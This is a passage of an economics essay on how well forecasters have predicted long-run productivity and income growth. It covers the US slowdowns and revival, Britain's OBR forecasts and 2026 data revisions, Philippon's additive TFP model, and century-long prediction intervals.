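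Nordhaus, in *Responses to the Productivity Slowdown*, complained that people were prescribing remedies without asking what had caused the slowdown. Forecasters also needed to know the cause. If oil was to blame, growth should have recovered when oil became cheap. If the old inventions were exhausted, growth would stay low until new ones took over. With most of the slowdown unexplained, a forecaster in 1980 had little basis for choosing between these explanations.

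Nordhaus later looked for slowdowns lasting five to twenty years in records going back to 1889, and found that the one beginning in the early 1900s was larger than the 1973 one. A forecaster in 1973 could not have known that a slowdown was coming, but a century-long record would have shown that one this large was possible.

### Permanent shocks or a trend with breaks

The slowdown also fed a dispute among statisticians about whether output has a trend line to return to. One possibility is that it does:

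$$\log y_t = a + g\,t + u_t, \qquad u_t = \rho\,u_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the gap between income and its line, $e_t$ is the year's new shock, and $\rho$ is the share of the gap that survives into the next year. If $\rho$ is 0.8, a recession that leaves income 5 percent below the line leaves it about 0.5 percent below after ten years. The other possibility is that each year's growth simply adds to wherever income happens to be:

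$$\log y_t = \log y_{t-1} + g + e_t$$

In this version nothing pulls income back, and the 5 percent loss never fades.

In 1982, Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long American economic time series, including output and output per person. In 13 of them, they could not reject the hypothesis that shocks are permanent. Many economists concluded that fitting a trend line to output was a mistake.

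Pierre Perron answered in 1989 that a few exceptional events had distorted the test results. If income returns to a trend line that bends once, a statistician who fits a single straight line to the whole period will find income far below it for decades, which looks like a permanent shock. Perron allowed for a one-time fall in level after the crash of 1929 and, in post-war data, a lower growth rate after 1973. With those changes, he could reject the hypothesis of permanent shocks for most of the series. On his reading, ordinary recessions fade and only those two events had lasting effects.

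Perron chose his break dates after seeing the data, which weakens his argument. Placing a break where a straight line fits worst will make the fit look better, so a fair test has to allow for the search. Ben-David and Papell's method does so, and it put the American break in 1929. Philippon's results also weaken Perron's argument, because post-war TFP growth in one year barely predicts growth in the next, as one would expect if shocks to the level of TFP are permanent.

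The two views differ first on where a forecast should start. In the slump of 1975, a forecaster who believed in a fixed trend would have predicted faster-than-average growth until income returned to the trend, while one who believed that shocks were permanent would have predicted average growth from the lower level.

The two models also imply very different prediction intervals. Suppose the typical yearly shock is 2 percent. If income returns to a line and $\rho$ is 0.8, the typical forecast error levels off at about 3 percent. If shocks are permanent, the error grows with the square root of time, to about 10 percent after 25 years and 20 percent after a century. Both calculations assume that the forecaster knows the average growth rate exactly and that it never changes.

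Perron's trend is therefore less reassuring than it looks. A forecaster using his method in 1972 could not have known about the 1973 break, and would have put a narrow interval around a trend whose growth rate was about to fall. Two breaks in a century are also too few to show how often to expect another. Between 1973 and 1995, growth in GDP per person seemed to have fallen permanently by 0.7 percentage points. If it had, income per person after a hundred years would be about half what the old trend predicted.

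## The revival of 1995 and the slowdown after 2005

By the mid-1990s, after two decades of slow productivity growth, most American forecasters had stopped expecting a recovery. They then had to change their minds twice in about ten years. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2017) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 1.5 percent a year in 1974–94, 2.8 percent in 1995–2004 and 1.3 percent in 2005–15. Growth has been somewhat better lately, averaging 1.6 percent a year since 2007 according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, published by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington.

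### Five years to notice the revival

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of long-run productivity growth that forecasters published at the start of each year. The table shows the estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel of mostly private economists.

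| Percent a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Two years into the revival, the estimates were slightly lower than at its start. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1 percent, the average of the previous 23 years. The big increases came only in early 2000. Part of that rise came from a change of definition in the late 1999 revision of the national accounts, which raised measured growth in earlier years too. The surveyed forecasters thought the revision added about 0.2 points.

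Poor data contributed to the delay. Statisticians first reported productivity growth of 0.7 percent for 1996, and two years later they had raised the figure to 2.5 percent. Anyone reading the official numbers in early 1997 would have concluded that productivity was slowing down. Edge and colleagues think this explains why economists didn't raise their estimates sooner, but their own calculations suggest that better data would have helped only a little. They show that forecasters behaved roughly as if they followed a simple rule:

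$$\hat g_t = \hat g_{t-1} + \lambda\,(\Delta p_t - \hat g_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is this year's estimate of trend growth, $\Delta p_t$ is the growth just measured, and $\lambda$ is the share of any surprise that the forecaster treats as a change in the trend. With $\lambda$ at 0.115, the rule tracks the published estimates closely, including the dip in 1997. Even with the revised data, which nobody had at the time, the rule raises the estimate only from 1.7 percent in 1995 to 1.8 percent in 1999.

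The rule has to be slow because growth in output per hour typically varies from year to year by about as much as the trend shifted in the 1990s. Even with two decades of earlier data for comparison, a shift of that size takes about five years to become statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. In early 2004, a standard test for a single break in the post-war record was still inconclusive. If trend growth had never changed, chance alone would produce a result that strong about 10 percent of the time, or about 1 percent of the time with farming included. If growth rises by one point and stays there, a forecaster using the rule will have raised the estimate by 0.46 points after five years and 0.7 points after ten, which is how long the American revival lasted.

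Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was right about 1996 and did better than the rule by doubting the official data rather than extending them. He argued against raising interest rates that year partly because he thought the official figures understated productivity. They implied that output per hour in many service industries had been falling for years, which he found hard to believe when profits were healthy and firms were spending heavily on computers.

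### The fast years carried forward

Once economists accepted the revival, many expected it to last. *Projecting Productivity Growth* (2002), by Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh, divided growth into its sources, gave information technology much of the credit for the revival, and projected each source separately. Its central projection was that productivity would grow 2.21 percent a year over the next decade, with a range from 1.33 to 2.92 percent depending mostly on how fast information technology improved.

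That soon looked too cautious. Figures available in early 2004 showed that output per hour had risen 4.8 percent in 2002 and 4.2 percent in 2003. In *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?* (2004), Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh raised their central projection to 2.6 percent, just as the fast growth was ending. The economist Robert Gordon had also raised his projection, from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.25 percent in 2000 and 2.5 percent in 2003. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve estimated in 2002 that growth of 2 to 2.75 percent was sustainable. In 2007, working with Stiroh, they still put the trend at about 2.25 percent.

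Bad data also contributed to the peak in the CBO's optimism. The CBO published its estimate of 2.7 percent in January 2001, when official figures put growth for the previous year at 4.4 percent. Three years later, statisticians had cut that figure to 2.8 percent.

Both the surveyed forecasters and Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh expected growth of 2.6 percent a year from 2004, which would have put output per hour in 2015 about 15 percent above its actual level. The CBO's forecast of 2.2 percent would have put it 10 percent above. The comparison is rough because Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh used a broader definition of output. In 2014 the CBO's estimate of potential output in 2017 was 7.3 percent below its 2007 projection. That difference reflects employment and investment as well as productivity, and includes lasting damage from the recession.

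*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, argues that if economists can find such different views of long-run growth plausible within a few years, then either the trend changes often or nobody can measure it at the time, or both. Both were probably true in the United States.

### A slowdown that began before the crisis

John Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, showed that growth in both output per hour and TFP had slowed several years before the recession. The financial crisis of 2008 therefore could not have started the slowdown.

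Fernald also checked whether the housing and credit boom had caused the slowdown, perhaps by drawing resources into unproductive building or finance. Neither the industry data nor the state data fit that explanation. The slowdown was in the industries that made information technology or used it intensively, which had also led the revival. He concluded that information technology had brought nearly a decade of exceptional gains, after which productivity growth returned to roughly its 1973–95 pace.

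The timing alone is weak evidence. Productivity growth varies so much that three or four weak years before 2008 could have been chance, and most of the later slow years followed a severe recession that may itself have hurt productivity. Fernald's account is convincing because the slowdown hit the same industries that had sped up in the 1990s, and there is no reason to expect that pattern from chance.

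If he is right, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh correctly identified the cause of the revival but projected it too far into the future. Reorganising warehouses and shops around computers raises output per hour to a new level. Growth is high while firms are reorganising and falls back when most of them have finished, even though they keep all the gains. Ten years of data from such a change look the same as ten years of data from a permanent rise in the growth rate.

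Fernald estimated that about three quarters of the gap in 2013 between actual output and the pre-recession trends came from lower potential output, so a stronger recovery could not close most of it. People took time to accept this. In 2014, about ten years into the slowdown, Brad DeLong, an economist who had read Fernald's numbers more hopefully, wrote in *Potential Output and Total Factor Productivity since 2000* that he was "slowly, hesitantly, and unwillingly" revising his beliefs about technological change.

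### Whether statisticians missed the growth

Smartphones, free maps and social networks spread in the same years that measured productivity growth slowed, so some economists suspected that the slowdown was a measurement error. If they were right, the benefits that GDP leaves out must have grown much faster after 2004 than before.

Syverson calculated that if growth had not slowed, American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, or more than $9,000 per person. Published estimates of the value consumers get from the internet and related technologies, beyond what they pay, are far smaller. He also found that productivity growth slowed in dozens of countries, and that it did not slow more in those that produced or used more information technology. If mismeasurement hid even a modest part of the missing output, the true growth of the digital industries would have to be several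 times the official figure.

The official prices of computers and related equipment understate how fast quality improves. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) corrected for this in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* and found that the slowdown in output per hour became slightly worse. American factories produced more of this equipment in 1995–2004 than later, so the correction raised measured growth more in that period.

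These results rule out free digital services as the main explanation. They are weaker evidence about products whose quality is always hard to measure, such as medical care. The unrecorded investment behind the J-curve could still account for perhaps 0.3 points a year, but most of the 1.5-point slowdown would remain. Britain's measured slowdown, however, included a large error of a kind that few people in this debate had been looking for.

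### Britain after 2008

Output per hour in Britain grew by about 2.2 percent a year before the financial crisis. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster since 2010, repeatedly predicted that growth would return to close to that rate, but it did not. In *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025), the OBR acknowledges that its successive projections were too optimistic and that over ten years it had cut its medium-term assumption from about 2.2 to 1.25 percent.

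The OBR made its largest single cut, of 0.6 percentage points, in November 2017. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025), the 1.25 percent figure was still a compromise, roughly halfway between the pre-crisis average of 2.2 percent and a post-crisis average of 0.5 percent. In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast again, to 0.7 percent in 2026, rising to 1.0 percent in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*.

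Simon Wren-Lewis, an Oxford economist, defended the forecasters on his blog, Mainly Macro (2017). He pointed out that British productivity had recovered after each downturn in the fifty years before the crisis, so it was reasonable to expect it to recover again. *The Missing Link*, from the London economic research institute NIESR, is much harsher, blaming the errors on the "statistical quirk" of expecting growth to return to its average without analysing what was driving productivity.

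Wren-Lewis has the better case for the first few years. Fifty years of recoveries are evidence, and in 2011 nobody had a theory that would have forecast growth of 0.5 percent for the next decade. His defence weakens with each year without a recovery. If the OBR had followed the rule that describes American forecasters, its forecasts would have moved more than half of the way from the old growth rate to the new one after seven years of disappointing growth. They moved more slowly than that from 2010 to 2017.

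In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics revised its historical figures using a new measure of hours worked. The old measure relied on a household survey and missed a good deal of holiday. Hours had therefore fallen further than the old figures showed, and output per hour had risen faster. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) gives the revised growth for 2010–24 as 1.0 percent a year instead of 0.4. A forecaster who extended the earlier 2.2 percent growth rate from 2010 would have overestimated output per hour in 2024 by 28 percent on the old figures and 18 percent on the new ones.

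The size of the revision depends on the period measured. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) gives productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year for 2009–19, revised up from 0.7. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) gives 1.0 percent for 2007–19, revised up from 0.5. The first period starts at the bottom of the recession and the second at the peak before it, which is enough to explain the difference.

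None of this made Britain richer. Output hardly changed, and growth in output per worker rose only from 0.6 to 0.7 percent a year. The OBR's old forecasts of output per hour now look more accurate for some years, but its forecasts of output do not, so some of the error is now in hours instead of productivity. David Miles, one of the OBR's three senior forecasters, said in City AM's *UK economy nearly a third smaller thanks to ‘catastrophically bad’ productivity slowdown* that fifteen years earlier people had expected GDP to be 30 percent higher than it turned out to be.

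The OBR's latest projection, from October 2026, is that trend productivity will grow by 0.7 percent in 2027, held down by energy prices, and by 1.1 percent in 2031. The OBR closed that forecast before the new productivity figures came out. It had spent a decade lowering its assumption towards the post-crisis average, and reached that average at about the time statisticians revised it to double its earlier value. Jessop (2026), in *Six questions and answers on the new productivity data*, points out that the OBR could reasonably keep its output forecast unchanged by raising its forecast of productivity and lowering its forecast of hours to match.

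### Forecasts for 38 countries

The British and American forecasters' errors were typical. In *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara studied the average forecasts of many professional forecasters for 38 countries that produce about 90 percent of world output. In 2010 these forecasters expected the world economy to grow by 3.3 percent in 2020. By 2018 they had lowered their long-term forecast to 2.5 percent. The pandemic shrank world output in 2020, so that year is useless as a test, but forecasts made ten years ahead were also too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010.

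On average, the long-range forecasts were too high by 1.2 percentage points a year and the three-year forecasts by 0.7. Over ten years, an error of 1.2 points a year makes the forecast level of output about 12 percent too high. Forecasters raised their long-term figure for world growth from 3.0 percent in 1998 to 3.4 percent in 2007, after several unusually good years, and then lowered their long-term forecasts for every country in the sample.

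The study covers only about one decade of outcomes, and one worldwide crisis caused many of the errors, so the 38 countries provide far fewer than 38 independent tests. The forecasts are also for total output, so their errors include errors about population. But Kose and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same optimism in other periods, with larger errors at longer horizons. Anyone using a consensus forecast for the next decade should probably lower it somewhat.

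### How many years of data to use

The updating rule that fits the American estimates puts about 70 percent of the weight on the last ten years. Using it is close to assuming that the last decade's growth will continue, and the two turns in American productivity show how inaccurate that assumption can be. The table uses Syverson's growth rates for each period to compare a recent average with the average since 1947.

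| Forecast from the end of | Years averaged | Growth extended | Actual growth | Error in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1974–94 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 12% too low in 2004 |
| 1994 | since 1947 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 6% too low in 2004 |
| 2004 | 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 1.3% | 18% too high in 2015 |
| 2004 | since 1947 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 11% too high in 2015 |

The longer average was also wrong both times, but its error was about half that of the recent average in the first case and two thirds in the second. It changed by only 0.1 percentage points between the two dates, while the recent average almost doubled.

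Even sixty years of data can be too few for a reliable long-range forecast. A line fitted to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures for US GDP per person from 1947 to 2007 rises by 2.2 percent a year and reaches about $86,000 in 2026, in 2017 dollars. Actual income is about $71,800, which is 17 percent below the line. Income was already almost 3 percent below it in 2007, and growth since then has averaged only 1.4 percent a year. *The 2% per capita growth rule* reports that a line fitted only up to 1980 was already more than 10 percent too high by 2007, so the financial crisis cannot be the whole reason post-war lines overshoot.

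GDP per person fell further behind its old trend than output per hour did. Extending output per hour at 2.3 percent a year, ITIF's average growth rate for 1947–2007, overestimates its 2025 level by only about 13 percent. After 1973, a rising share of people in work made up for much of the productivity slowdown. After 2007, that share fell as the large post-war generation began to retire, which added to the effect of slower productivity growth.

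The line fitted to 1880–1929 forecasts $52,000, which misses today's income by more than the 1947–2007 line does, and in the opposite direction. A line from 1870 to the present comes closer than either, though how close depends on the starting year. The next table starts from actual income in various years and grows it by exactly 2 percent a year. For 1870 it uses an income of about $3,500, calculated from the 1929 level and Jones's growth rate for the years between.

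| Starting year | Forecast for 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | $77,000 | 7% too high |
| 1929 | $67,000 | 7% too low |
| 1947 | $72,000 | 1% too high |
| 1973 | $82,000 | 15% too high |
| 2007 | $81,000 | 13% too high |

The longest forecasts are the most accurate here, the opposite of what one would normally expect. The years 1973 and 2007 were both peaks before recessions, and a forecast that starts at a peak carries the boom's higher income into every later year. The forecasts from older starting points also benefit from hindsight, since an observer in 1929 would have had little reason to choose a rate as high as 2 percent.

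Extending the growth rate of a slow decade also fails. *The new century brings remarkable downshift in per-capita GDP growth*, an essay from the Washington think tank R Street, calculated that income per person grew by 2.22 percent a year from 1950 to 2000 but by only 0.89 percent a year over the next fifteen years. Extending the 0.89 percent rate from 2015 gives an income for 2026 that is about 10 percent too low, because growth has averaged almost 1.9 percent a year since 2015. Revisions have also raised the rate for the slow years to about 1.1 percent. The essay's author did not extend the slow rate, and guessed that people predicting stagnation would be wrong, as they had been in the 1940s.

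The best choice of window depends on whether changes in growth are permanent. The rule that Edge and colleagues used assumes they are, so it gives the same growth forecast for fifty years ahead as for next year. In the United States, the slow period after 1973 and the fast one after 1995 both ended, so a forecaster looking several decades ahead does better to move the estimate most of the way back to the long-run average. The OBR does something similar in *Productivity growth long term*, where growth over fifty years averages 1.8 percent, between the British averages for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

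Britain also shows why a forecaster should not pull the estimate all the way back to the old average. Even on the new figures, output per hour grew at less than half its pre-crisis rate from 2010 to 2024, and a forecaster who expected the old average to return was wrong throughout. Growth did reach 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026, *Q3 2026*). By the rule above, one such year should raise an estimate of 1.0 percent to about 1.2 percent.

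## Whether growth is exponential or adds a fixed amount each year

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, thinks forecasts from the post-war decades were too high because they assumed a constant percentage growth rate. In his additive model, American total factor productivity rises by a roughly fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth falls as its level rises.

### Two models fitted to 1947–83

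If $A_t$ is the level of TFP in year $t$, the two models predict its level $\tau$ years later as

$$\text{exponential: } A_{t+\tau} = A_t\,e^{g\tau} \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } A_{t+\tau} = A_t + b\,\tau$$

where $g$ is a constant growth rate and $b$ a constant yearly gain. Philippon fitted both to US data for 1947–83 and used them to predict 1984–2019. The exponential forecast ended far above actual TFP, while the additive forecast stayed close to it.

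With TFP set to 1 in 1947, he estimates a gain of about 0.025 a year, so growth starts at 2.5 percent. After 40 years TFP has doubled to 2, and the same gain amounts to 1.25 percent growth. By 2019 TFP is 2.8 and growth is 0.9 percent. On these round numbers, TFP rose from 1 to 1.9 between 1947 and 1983. A forecaster who expected it to rise by the same proportion over the next 36 years would have predicted 3.6 for 2019, which is 29 percent too high.

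Philippon first published the model in 2022, when the slowdown in productivity growth was already well known. The test shows that the additive form fits data that were not used to estimate it, but he had seen those data before he proposed it.

### The slowdowns as a gradual decline

If growth is additive, forecasters in 1973 and 2004 were wrong to expect a constant percentage rate, and at least part of each later slowdown needs no special cause. The table shows how much by comparing actual growth of output per hour in American business with the growth implied by a yearly TFP gain of 0.025. The implied rate is the percentage growth in TFP multiplied by 1.5, to allow for the extra capital that higher TFP brings about.

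| Period | Additive model | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 1973–95 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1995–2004 | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 2004–15 | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The model accounts for about half of the fall in growth after 1973. It predicts a slow decline rather than a sudden drop, so the oil shocks or some other cause must account for the rest. It does not predict the revival of 1995 at all. But it comes closer than a constant 2.3 percent in three of the four periods, and it explains why growth after 2004 was lower than in the 1950s and 1960s without a separate claim that inventions were running out.

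The additive model does not explain why the yearly gain stays constant. The number of American researchers rose fivefold, so each one must have been adding much less to TFP, even in absolute terms. Philippon accepts that his model leaves this unexplained.

### Testing the models on longer records

Philippon also made forecasts from successive post-war years, updating the trend as new data came in. At a ten-year horizon the typical error was 4.7 percent of average TFP for the additive model and 6.4 percent for the exponential one. At twenty years the errors were 6.9 and 11.2 percent.

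To see whether chance could produce such a gap, he simulated 5,000 histories in which TFP grew exponentially, by an average of 1.36 percent a year. The additive model did better by more than 1.5 percentage points in only 2 percent of them, and in 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow. He therefore rejects exponential growth when the gap exceeds 1.5 points. The actual gap was 1.6 points in one version of his test, but only 1.35 in another that updates the trend faster. The simulations also assume that the underlying growth rate never changed, so the test can at most rule out growth at a constant percentage. It remains possible that growth was exponential but the percentage fell once, around 1973.

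*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) used data from 1890 to 2022 and let the trend change in both models. (This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the Charles Jones of the 1929 forecast.) They started with a 90 percent probability on the exponential model and revised it according to how well each model forecast TFP ten years ahead. The data were inconclusive until about 1960, partly because of the jump around 1930. By the end of the record, almost all the probability had moved to the additive model. When they used only the data for 1909–49 that Robert Solow had in 1957, the probabilities barely moved, so Solow had no good reason to reject the exponential form.

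They also argue that professional forecasters behave as if growth were additive, because their productivity forecasts match the additive model better. This is weak evidence because the survey they use collects only a single average growth rate over ten years, which doesn't show the path forecasters expect growth to take. Forecasters who believed in exponential growth and lowered their estimates after several slow years would have given much the same answers.

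### Other countries

In Philippon's data for 23 countries since 1950, the average ten-year error was 10 percent for the additive model and 16 percent for the exponential one. In the 2026 paper, the additive model has the smaller error in all but one country. The exception is Ireland according to the text but Greece according to the table of errors. Total factor productivity in Taiwan and South Korea also rose in nearly straight lines when their economies were growing fastest.

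However, most of these countries were catching up with the United States, so their growth would have slowed anyway, as a comment on the blog post *Is growth linear not exponential* points out. The countries that had the least to copy are the relevant test of growth at the frontier, but there are few of them.

The yearly gain was not constant everywhere either. In units of American TFP in 1947, it fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan. Forecasts that extended the earlier gains would have been far too high for both. The gain rose slightly in the United States, from 0.023 to 0.027, and stayed at 0.026 in Denmark.

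Jones and colleagues make more cautious claims in their latest abstract than in earlier versions. They call American TFP growth "conditionally additive", meaning that, given the current trend, the next gain does not depend on the level of TFP. They say only that the international data are consistent with the model.

### Breaks in 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line cannot describe several centuries of growth. Philippon finds a break in American TFP around 1930, which he credits partly to electricity, and earlier breaks around 1650 and 1830, for which he uses British GDP per person to approximate TFP. With TFP set to 1 in 1930, the yearly gain was about 0.001 after 1650, 0.005 after 1830 and 0.042 after 1930.

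The last jump looks ninefold partly because he switches from British to American data in 1930. Using American data alone, Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, with TFP set to 1 in 1890. That increase is still large, but less than half the size of the ninefold jump.

Philippon describes the whole history with a simple rule. In most years the expected gain stays the same, but with a small probability $p$ a new technological era begins and resets it:

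$$b_{t+1} = \begin{cases} b_t & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ \xi A_t & \text{with probability } p\end{cases}$$

Here $\xi$ is the growth rate at the start of the new era. Growth is purely additive if $p$ is 0 and exponential if $p$ is 1, since the gain is then always proportional to the level of TFP. He puts $p$ at no more than 1 percent a year.

Because each new gain is proportional to the level already reached, TFP can still multiply from one era to the next. It rose by about 60 percent between 1650 and 1830, doubled by 1930, and has grown almost fivefold since. Over several eras, this looks like exponential growth in steps, or growth that is faster than exponential. The model doesn't explain when breaks happen or how large they are, which is a fair criticism made in the blog post.

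### Whether the fit is better or only more flexible

A line with a break has more adjustable parameters than a curve with a constant growth rate, so it will usually fit better even when it is wrong. The commenter on the blog post showed this by simulating 133 years of exponential growth and fitting both forms to the data. The line with one break consistently fitted better than the exponential curve that had generated the data.

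*Report likelihood ratios*, a LessWrong post, found a different problem in the American data since 1954. The data were about 50 times as probable under the additive model as under the exponential one, but mostly because percentage growth in TFP had become less volatile. The additive model predicts this decline, since shocks of a fixed size matter less as TFP rises. Once the post allowed volatility to decline in both models, the ratio fell to 1.56. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would then put the additive model at 61 percent. On the long British series, an exponential model with the same number of breaks did much better than the additive one, although the post warns that its optimisation may have failed.

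Jones and colleagues answer much of this criticism for the United States. They allow both models the same number of breaks, give the exponential model an extra one in one test, and also let volatility change. The additive model still gets nearly all the probability each time. But their ten-year forecasts overlap. Forecasts made in 2000 and 2001, for example, share nine years, so a single run of slow growth counts against the exponential model many times. They reduce the weight of the evidence to a quarter, but this much overlap could justify a larger reduction. In Philippon's earlier tests, only the one-year forecasts, which do not overlap, failed to settle the question.

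The two forms are also hard to tell apart over short periods. If both start from a TFP level of 1 and the same growth rate, the gap between them after $t$ years is

$$e^{gt} - 1 - gt \approx \frac{(gt)^2}{2}$$

Philippon estimates roughly that, with growth of 2 percent and measurement noise of 1 percent, the gap between the exponential and linear paths reaches twice the noise after about ten years. This is optimistic because shocks to post-war TFP seem to be permanent, so they accumulate. With typical shocks of 1.2 percent a year, the gap takes about 30 years to reach twice their accumulated size, even if the forecaster knows the initial growth rate exactly.

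There is therefore strong evidence that percentage growth in American TFP has fallen since the post-war boom, but only moderate evidence that TFP follows a straight line. A curve between an exponential and a straight line could fit about as well.

### Income per person is not TFP

When TFP rises by a fixed amount each year, the yearly increase in income per person gets larger, although its percentage growth still falls. This is because, once investment has adjusted, income is proportional to $A^{1.5}$, where $A$ is TFP, if capital's share of income is a third and hours per person stay the same.

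Some researchers have applied the additive form directly to GDP per person. Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, compared the two forms in 18 rich countries for 1960–2013 and found that a straight line fitted better in most of them. Kitov and Kitov (2021), in *Real GDP per capita*, found that American GDP per person rose by an average of $643 a year between 1960 and 2018, in 2011 dollars, with no clear upward trend in the annual gain. But the result depends on the data. In the Maddison figures, the average gain after 2000 was about 75 percent of the earlier average, while in another widely used database it was 99 percent.

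Both studies use data starting in 1960, which favours linear growth. The next table compares forecasts of American income per person in 2026, in 2017 dollars, based on data from several periods. Each forecast extends either the average yearly gain or the average growth rate between the first and last years of its period. Actual income per person is about $71,800.

| Years used | Fixed amount | Error | Fixed percentage | Error |
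|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | $20,000 | 72% too low | $53,000 | 26% too low |
| 1947–1973 | $57,000 | 21% too low | $107,000 | 49% too high |
| 1947–2007 | $68,000 | 5% too low | $84,000 | 17% too high |

Forecasts that add a fixed amount each year do better after the war and very badly before it. They are too low every time, even when the period ends at a peak, as in 1973 and 2007. This fits Philippon's view that yearly gains in income should grow, and it is evidence against assuming that income itself grows by a fixed amount each year.

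### Income in 2100

Philippon forecast GDP for 2060 with population held constant. The exponential model gives 2 times the 2020 level (range 1.6 to 2.6), and the additive model gives 1.59 times (range 1.42 to 1.76). The next table extends his method from 2026 to 2100, starting from income of $71,800 and using his estimates of 1.2 percent TFP growth for the exponential model and a yearly gain of 0.027 for the additive model. The ranges allow for two standard errors in the estimated trend.

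| Forecast | Average growth of income | Income per person in 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent trend | 2.0% | $311,000 | |
| Exponential TFP | 1.8% | $270,000 | $174,000–$418,000 |
| Additive TFP | 1.0% | $150,000 | $127,000–$173,000 |
| Fixed yearly gain in income since 1947 | 0.7% | $125,000 | |

In the additive TFP forecast, income growth falls from about 1.3 percent now to 0.8 percent in 2100. Actual growth has been faster, at almost 1.9 percent a year since 2015, but eleven years are too few to count heavily against the model.

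The additive range is narrow because it assumes no new technological era begins. If the chance of a new era is 1 percent a year, Philippon's upper limit, the chance of at least one before 2100 is about 50 percent. If an era beginning in 2060 raised TFP growth to 3.3 percent (his estimate for the United States after 1930) and the yearly gain then stayed constant, income in 2100 would be about $370,000, more than the 2 percent trend predicts.

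## A statistical model of growth over the next hundred years

The ranges from Philippon's two models allow for error in estimating the trend but not for later changes in it. A prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, has to allow for both. The hard part is estimating how much average growth can change over a century, because the record is not much longer than that.

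### If every year's growth is independent

Suppose growth varies around a fixed average, and one year's growth has no bearing on the next. A forecast of average growth over the next $h$ years can then miss because those years turn out unusually good or bad, or because the forecaster misjudged the average from $T$ years of data. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, combine the two errors:

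$$\text{standard error} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{h}+\frac{1}{T}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. If it is 4 percentage points and the forecaster has 150 years of data, the standard error of the forecast for average growth over the next century is 0.52 points. A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, so if the central forecast is 2 percent, the interval runs from 1.15 to 2.85 percent. Income in a hundred years would then be between three and seventeen times today's.

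Actual American growth was much more variable than this before 1947 and much less variable afterwards. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) gives a standard deviation of 7.8 points for 1901–46 and 2.4 points for 1947–2014, or about 5.3 points for the whole period. The table repeats the calculation with these figures, keeping the average at 2 percent.

| Data | Standard deviation | 90% interval for the next century | Multiple of today's income |
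|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years, illustrative | 4.0 | 1.15–2.85% | 3.1–17 |
| 1901–2014 | 5.3 | 0.8–3.2% | 2.2–23 |
| 1947–2014 | 2.4 | 1.4–2.6% | 3.9–13 |

The last row is right only if depressions and world wars never happen again. A forecaster could also assume that the future will be as calm as the post-war years but estimate the average from the whole record. That gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 percent, almost the same as the illustrative case.

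### Slow drifts in average growth

All of these intervals assume that the true average never changes. Suppose instead that it takes a small random step each year, typically a tenth of a percentage point up or down. Nobody could see such steps in data that swing by 2.4 points or more from year to year, but over a century they typically add up to a full point. They add an error to the forecast of average growth of about

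$$s\sqrt{\frac{h}{3}}$$

where $s$ is the typical step. For a century this comes to 0.58 points, slightly more than the whole standard error in the illustrative case. With both errors, the 90 percent interval widens to 0.7–3.3 percent, or from 2 to 25 times today's income. Good and bad years tend to cancel over a longer horizon, but the error from drift keeps growing.

A forecaster therefore needs to know how long changes in growth last. Müller and Watson try to estimate this from the slow movements in the data alone. They describe the growth record with its average and twelve smooth waves of different lengths. For the 68 years from 1947 to 2014, the slowest wave takes 136 years to complete a cycle and the fastest about 11, so the waves leave out ordinary booms and recessions. This reduces 68 years of quarterly figures to thirteen numbers. Each is an average over many quarters, so it is approximately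 normally distributed even if growth in a single quarter is not.

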